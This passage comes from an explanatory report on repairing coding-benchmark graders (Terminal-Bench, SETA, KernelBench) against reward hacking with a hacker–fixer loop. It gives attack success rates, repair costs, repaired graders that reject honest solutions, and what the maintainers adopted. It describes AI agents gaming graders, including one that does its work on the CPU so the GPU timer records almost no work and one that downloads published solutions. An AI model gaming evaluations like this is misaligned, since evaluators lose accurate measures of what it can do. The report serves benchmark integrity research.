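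| Attack, known exploits | 95.4% → 5.2% | 98.7% → 15.9% | 67.9% → 0% |
| Attack, with the grader's code | 99.3% → 63.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 98.1% → 81.1% |
| Honest solution | 93.1% → 91.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% | 98.7% → 98.1% |

The rates before repair on Terminal-Bench are so high partly because the team chose tasks that Luna could exploit. They don't contradict the audit.

Much of the protection comes from the separate container. On Terminal-Bench, it cut the success rate of known exploits from 95.4% to 18.3% before the loop had repaired anything. When the researchers ran the loop without the container, those exploits still worked in 82% of attempts after 15 rounds. These results are good evidence for the Berkeley team's conclusion that isolation matters more than individual patches.

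Repeated repair also helps, but with diminishing returns. Unhinted attacks fell from 30.1% after separation to 18.3% after two rounds of repair, then to 12.1% after thirteen more.

An attacker who has the grader's code still usually succeeds. Evaluators normally hide that code during a run, but Terminal-Bench is public, so an agent with web access might be able to find it.

Model fees for the October repairs averaged $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. At the SETA average, repairing all 1,376 of its tasks would cost about $2,300. These estimates leave out some of the judging and preparation. The only figure for June is a total of about $5,000, which includes the experiments as well as the repairs.

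### Graders that reject honest work

The June table lists 98% for honest KernelBench solutions, but the loop's final grader originally rejected all of them, along with every attack. To save money, the researchers had replaced the solver with the benchmark's fixed reference solution, which never calls `load_inline`, the standard PyTorch function for adding a custom kernel. When a fixer blocked that function, the reference still passed, so the loop didn't detect the problem. The team then showed the fixer a rejected solution and had it relax two rules, which restored the 98% without letting the attacks back in.

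On Terminal-Bench, a real solver checked each repair, but the repaired graders still rejected about one in seven of the honest solutions they had accepted before. In one task, the agent has to debug a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The fixer added a test that compares the program's gradients with a reference. This test stops agents from faking success but also rejects solutions that add a penalty term to the model.

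Stricter repairs weren't always safer either. When the June team stopped letting the hacker read the grader, the share of honest solutions that the repaired tasks accepted rose from 65% to 77%, and the success rate of unhinted attacks rose only slightly, from 17% to 22%. But published exploits worked in 56% of attempts on these repaired tasks, compared with 52% on the original tasks. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the repairs added new shell code that those exploits could use.

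The three checks in the October version reduce this problem. With them, honest success on Terminal-Bench fell to 91.2%, and the success rate of attacks with the grader's code fell to 63.1%. Without them, those rates fell to 71.2% and 57.5%. Blocking about 6 more points of attacks is not worth losing 20 points of honest solutions in a benchmark.

Testing a repaired grader only against recorded solutions does not ensure that it will accept other honest solutions. On a task about an image classifier, one repaired grader accepted all 11 recorded solutions. A fresh solver's program then failed because it needed a file that was missing from the list of copied outputs. The software rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file to the list. On SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate still fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

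### Unknown attacks and unclear instructions

On a KernelBench task about computing averages, the October loop stopped after five repairs because Terra could no longer find an exploit, but Opus 5 still found one. It did the calculation on the CPU and sent only tiny operations to the GPU, so the GPU timer recorded almost no work.

The fixer isn't allowed to edit a task's instructions, so it can't clarify unclear ones. One task told the agent to find suspicious web requests by capturing network traffic. The agent instead read the addresses in the application's source code and reported them correctly. That is cheating only if the task is meant to test traffic capture rather than finding the addresses. A fixer that enforces one reading may reject a solution that is sensible under the other. Bercovich and colleagues label 849 exploit runs as following the letter of the instructions but not their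 intent, so the audit's count depends partly on such judgements.

Some requirements are clear but impossible to check. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. The container looks the same afterwards whether or not the agent overwrote the file first, so no change to the tests can detect an agent that skipped that step.

### What the maintainers adopted

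Terminal-Bench's maintainers first changed how they scored submissions. In April 2026, they announced in a *leaderboard integrity update* that they would require trajectories for all passing runs, that a judging model would review them, and that runs with reward hacking would score 0. They had already rescored runs in which one company's agent downloaded solutions from the web.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 later repaired some of the tasks. It was available by August 2026, when *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) used it. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re report that their own audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. According to Harbor's page for Terminal-Bench 2.1, 26 tasks were modified, and resistance to reward hacking was one of several reasons. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, so many of the changes probably helped honest agents rather than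 closing exploits.

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, including 2 whose solutions were public. They thanked Bercovich, among others, for reporting problems or working on fixes. They also introduced version numbers so that users would know what to do with old results. If the middle number changes, the grader has changed, for instance to close an exploit, and users should regrade their saved runs.

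None of these announcements credits the hacker–fixer loop. Zeng and colleagues write that the official Terminal-Bench repository has adopted an earlier version of the loop, but they don't say when. They say it is used there to audit tasks for exploits, so it is unclear whether the maintainers have merged any of the repaired graders.
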